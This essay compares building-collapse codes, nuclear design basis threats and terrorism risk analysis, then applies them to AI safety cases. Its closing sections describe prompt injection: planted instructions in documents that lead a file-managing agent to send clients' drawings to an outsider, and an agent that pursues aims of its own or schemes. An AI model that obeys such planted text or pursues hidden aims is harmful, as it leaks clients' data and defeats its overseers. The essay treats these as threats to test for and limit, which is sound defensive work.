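In 1968 a gas explosion in one flat brought down a corner of Ronan Point, an apartment tower in London. Engineers call this a progressive collapse, in which a local failure spreads from part to part until a disproportionately large share of the building falls. England then became the first nation to address progressive collapse explicitly in its building standards. The IRA's bombing campaign was another reason for doing so, according to *UFC 4-023-03* (2005), an earlier edition of the US military's rules on the subject.

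The current edition of the US Department of Defense's *Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (2009) cites the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City. The attack killed 168 people, most of whom died from the partial collapse of the building rather than the blast itself. The rules, last amended in 2024, apply to new military buildings of three or more storeys and are stricter for buildings that hold more people or have critical functions.

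They deliberately leave the cause of the damage undefined. The Department argues that progressive collapses, whether from attacks, vehicle impacts or natural causes, have been too rare for anyone to estimate the probability of a particular hazard. Its risk assessment therefore considers only the consequences.

The main test is the alternate path method. An engineer deletes one column from a three-dimensional computer model and checks whether the rest of the building can bridge the gap. The rules specify at least three places on the outside of the building: near the middle of a long side, near the middle of a short side, and at a corner. The engineer also tests places where the layout changes abruptly. At each place, the engineer repeats the analysis on the first storey, at mid-height, just below the roof, and above any splice or change in column size. For a ten-storey building with a splice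 at the third storey, that means the first, fourth, fifth and tenth storeys, or 12 analyses for the three basic places.

Interior columns need the same test where there is underground parking or uncontrolled public access, presumably because someone could bring a bomb there. If two columns stand very close together, the engineer removes both at once. The building fails the test if any remaining member or connection exceeds its limit, and the engineer must then strengthen the part that failed and every similar part of the building.

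This test still uses calibrated factors. The engineer multiplies the strength of the remaining members by the resistance factors from the ordinary steel or concrete code, because steel is as variable after an explosion as before. The engineer leaves out only the probability of losing the column, and assumes it is lost.

A building that meets the collapse rules can still collapse if a large bomb destroys several columns. According to the national load standard, it is usually impractical to design an ordinary structure for severe loads on a large part of it. Where the military knows of a specific explosive threat, designers must meet the collapse rules and also strengthen the building against that threat.

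The Eurocodes take a similar approach. EN 1990 requires that explosions, impacts and human errors do not damage a structure out of proportion to the original cause. EN 1991-1-7, which covers accidental loads, separates identified causes, such as a vehicle impact, from unspecified ones (Calgaro, 2011, *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes*). For unspecified causes, designers can strengthen the key elements that hold the building up (*Steel Buildings in Europe*) or choose a design that survives the loss of a single member.

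Neither edition of EN 1991-1-7 specifies a standard bomb for designers to plan for. The 2006 edition does not specifically deal with terrorism, warfare or external explosions, according to GlobalSpec's *Eurocode 1* (2023). The new edition, BSI's *Eurocode 1* (2025), excludes high explosives that detonate and moves the robustness strategies to EN 1990. But a rule that covers unspecified causes of damage still helps after a bombing, because the rest of the building has to carry loads across the same gap whether a truck or a bomb destroyed the column.

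Calgaro distinguishes this kind of robustness from strength. If a building depends on one cantilever beam for its stability, the building is not robust, however strong the beam is. The beam could withstand every load in the code, but a terrorist or an undiscovered form of brittle fracture might still break it. A larger safety factor on the beam would not remove the building's dependence on it.

JCSS's *Annex A* adds that unexpected causes of failure are more likely in unconventional structures, especially those that use new materials or design concepts, and recommends an explicit robustness requirement for them. AI agents are new in both respects, so the same reasoning favours such a requirement for them even if we ignore attackers.

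### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators specify the attacker instead of the damage. Their design basis threat describes the adversary a plant must be able to defeat, including the attackers' training, weapons, vehicles and tactics.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. They may strike at several entry points at once, have help from an employee, and use vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. The Commission keeps more detailed figures secret, which makes it harder for real attackers to plan a force just large enough to win.

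The operator has to show that its defences would work against such an attack, but does not have to estimate how likely one is. In 2005 Congress required the Commission to test each plant's defences at least once every three years, with exercises in which a mock attack team tries to reach and disable vital equipment.

Someone still has to decide how capable an attacker to plan for. American nuclear plants do not have to defend against attacks by an enemy state, because that is the government's job. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office questioned whether the Commission had based its revised threat on intelligence about terrorists or on what it thought private guards could reasonably be expected to defeat. A design basis threat can also go out of date. The Commission added vehicle bombs to its design basis threat in 1994, a year after terrorists used one against the World Trade Center.

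### The dispute over attack probabilities

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to divide its budget among a vast number of possible targets. It turned to probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents, and calculated risk with the formula:

Risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences

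In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), a National Research Council committee criticised the department's model of bioterrorism. The model used expert estimates of the probability of each choice terrorists might make, such as which pathogen to release, much as a reactor model uses failure rates for valves. The committee advised the department not to use the model in its existing form and to represent terrorists as intelligent adversaries who choose the attack that best serves their aims.

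Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorist attacks are not fundamentally different in this respect from natural disasters or engineering failures. There is also a practical case for their position, because a government that protects one port and not another has judged the ports' relative risk, even if it refuses to write down a number.

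Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers can react to the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them. Those two attacks then have a probability of zero, although the experts considered them the most likely. If another attacker picks whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true even if it was generated at random.

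Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may know things that the defender doesn't. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at both. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he seems certain to choose plan B, and the defender should apparently spend everything on defending B's target.

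But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. If so, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns B will fail and switches to A. The next table extends Brown and Cox's calculation to every combination.

| Expected deaths | Defend A heavily | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can't research either plan | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
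| Attacker can research B | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Attacker can research both | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst of the three | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending B is best only if the attacker learns nothing new. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn should defend both targets, because the expected number of deaths then never exceeds 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation. The defender considers all the attack probabilities consistent with what they know and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

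An attacker who can research both plans attacks only when success is certain. The chance of any attack therefore falls from 100% to 72%, but expected deaths with both targets lightly defended are 144,000, compared with 120,000 when the attacker can't do any research. This case has been described as the one with the lowest risk, which is true of the number of attacks but not of the number of deaths.

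Records of past attacks can mislead in the same way. In another invented example, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. The defender does not know that some attackers are elite and others ordinary.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
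| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups. Its overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of the B attacks. If the stronger defences push everyone towards B and each group's success rates stay the same, the share of all attacks that succeed will rise from 29% to about 49%. A company that ranks attacks on its AI agent by their past success rates could make the same mistake.

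Brown and Cox overstate their case when they cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that experts predict the actions of other nations and political leaders slightly worse than random guesses would. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some people consistently did much better than chance. Better forecasters would not remove the main objection, though, because an attacker could still respond to an accurate forecast.

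The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Brown and Cox use probabilities in their own example for the success of each plan. They object to assigning a fixed probability to the attacker's choice when the analyst could model how the attacker chooses.

### Spending against chance and against a strategist

How a defender should spend a limited budget also depends on whether the threat is random or strategic. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the problem for both cases, assuming that each dollar spent at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. They found that the defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is strategic.

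Suppose a company has $10 million to protect three sites. Without protection, a flood or an attack would do $100 million of damage at site A, $80 million at B and $60 million at C. Each $1 million of protection prevents $5 million of damage at A or B and $6 million at C. A flood is equally likely to hit any of the three, while an attacker would choose the site where an attack would do the most damage.

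| Spending | Damage at A, B and C ($ million) | Average damage from a flood | Damage from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 |
| $10 million on C | 100, 80, 0 | 60 | 100 |
| $7 million on A and $3 million on B | 65, 65, 60 | 63 | 65 |

Money spent at C reduces the average damage from a flood the most, so a company worried only about floods should spend all of it there. But this doesn't reduce the damage from an attack, because the attacker wouldn't choose C anyway. Protecting A and B instead cuts the damage from an attack by $35 million and adds only about $3 million to the average damage from a flood.

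The difference is sometimes larger, and a defender who faces both threats has to weigh them against each other. Emergency planners often look for measures that help in any kind of disaster, which they call the all-hazards approach. Zhuang and Bier (2007) point out that this approach does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond.

### Adversarial risk analysis

A defender who assumes the worst may spend too much defending against attacks that nobody wants to carry out. Game theory offers a more precise answer, but standard models often require each side to know the other's goals. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), Rios Insua, Rios and Banks proposed a compromise in which the defender describes the attacker's possible goals and knowledge, gives each possibility a probability, and works out what each kind of attacker would do against each defence. This gives a probability of attack,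 which can change with the defence.

Brown and Cox's two targets illustrate the method. Suppose the attacker can see the defences but can't research the plans in advance. The defender doesn't know whether the attacker would be satisfied with any successful attack or wants to kill as many people as possible, and assigns probability q to the second goal.

If the defender protects B heavily, an attacker who only wants to succeed still chooses B, with 60,000 expected deaths. One who wants to maximise deaths switches to A, where the expected number is 300,000. The overall expectation is:

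60,000 × (1 − q) + 300,000 × q = 60,000 + 240,000q

If the defender protects both targets lightly, both kinds of attacker choose B and the expected number of deaths is 120,000. The two defences are equally good when q is 25%. If the defender thinks there is a more than 25% chance that the attacker wants to maximise deaths, protecting both targets is better.

The probability of an attack on A is q under the first defence and zero under the second, so no single figure would work in the department's risk formula. The defender also doesn't need to know q as precisely as the formula seems to require, because any value above 25% leads to the same decision.

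The method still relies on guesses about how the attacker thinks. The attacker may be trying to predict the defender, who is trying to predict the attacker, and analysts have to stop this reasoning at some point. If the defender has left out the attacker's real goal, the calculation will not reveal it.

### What carries over to an AI safety case

An AI developer can design against a specified attacker instead of a distribution of loads, as nuclear regulators do. Suppose the architecture firm worries that someone will plant instructions in the documents its file-managing agent reads. The safety case could describe an attacker who knows which model the firm uses, can insert text into any incoming document, and can try 10,000 wordings on a private copy of the agent, but can't log in as an employee. Each assumed limit on the attacker needs its own evidence. The assumption about logging in, for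 example, would have to be supported by a test of the firm's login system.

The firm should then judge the agent by the best attack its testers find, not by the average. If even three of 500 planted instructions make the agent send drawings to an outsider, the agent fails the test.

The firm can also adapt the alternate path method by assuming that one safeguard has failed and checking whether the others limit the loss. It can do this for the agent's resistance to planted instructions, the employee who checks deletions, and the backup. If one event could defeat several safeguards, the firm should assume that they fail together, as with columns that stand side by side. If the same administrator's password controls both the deletion check and the backup, an attacker who steals it defeats both, so the firm has to check whether the remaining safeguards would limit the loss.

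The result may be a limit on harm that holds whatever the cause. If the agent can open only the project it is working on, it can't leak more than one client's drawings, whether it makes a mistake, obeys an attacker or pursues aims of its own. Such a limit works well when a system's permissions determine how much harm it can do, but less well when a single answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, could cause the whole harm. Then the developer depends more on showing that the stated attacker can't get the answer.

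Approval also has to be temporary. The firm could repeat its attack tests on a fixed schedule and whenever someone publishes a new technique, as well as rechecking the agent after every change. If a real attacker is more capable than the one the firm described, the firm should revise the description and test again. The safety case should name a person who can suspend the agent, since Singh's proof about the limits of testing applies only if nobody can withdraw the approval.

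### Combining calibrated and worst-case branches

A safety case can contain a calibrated branch for accidents and a separate branch for attacks. For the architecture firm, the claim in the first branch would be that the chance of permanently losing a file through ordinary mistakes is below 1 in 1,000 a year. The claim in the second would be that no attacker within the stated limits can destroy more than one day's work or obtain more than one client's drawings. The firm should use the agent only if both claims hold, and a wide margin on one should not make up for a failure on the other.

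The safety case for the fictional company RobotCorp assigned probabilities to malice, scheming and mistakes and added them up. The addition is valid if all three figures are sound, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. RobotCorp could support its 1 in 40,000 for mistakes with test results and failure rates, but its 1 in 20,000 for malice depends on what attackers decide to do. If the true chance of a malicious failure were 1 in 100, the total would also be about 1 in 100, and mistakes would contribute only a quarter of 1% of the risk. RobotCorp's total of 1 in 10,000 would not show that almost all of the risk came from malice, the least certain figure.

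A single total also encourages bad trades. If RobotCorp made mistakes ten times rarer, it would free up 1 in 44,000 of its failure budget and could use this to justify weaker protection against malice. Attackers might notice and try more often, which would make the malice estimate behind that decision wrong.

The branches still affect each other, so reviewers should check every change against both. A fire door that unlocks when the alarm sounds helps people escape, but an intruder can open it by setting off the alarm. Similarly, an agent that automatically retries failed tasks finishes more ordinary work but also gives a planted instruction more chances to succeed.

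The firm has one budget, so it must compare spending on accidents with spending on attacks, but it can do so without a precise estimate of the probability of an attack. Suppose $20,000 would either cut the chance of an accidental loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year or close a route that an attacker could use to cause the same loss. The first option lowers the yearly chance of a loss by 1 in 2,000, so closing the route is the better purchase if the yearly chance that someone would successfully use it is higher than that. The firm may not know whether that chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 200, but closing the route is better in either case.
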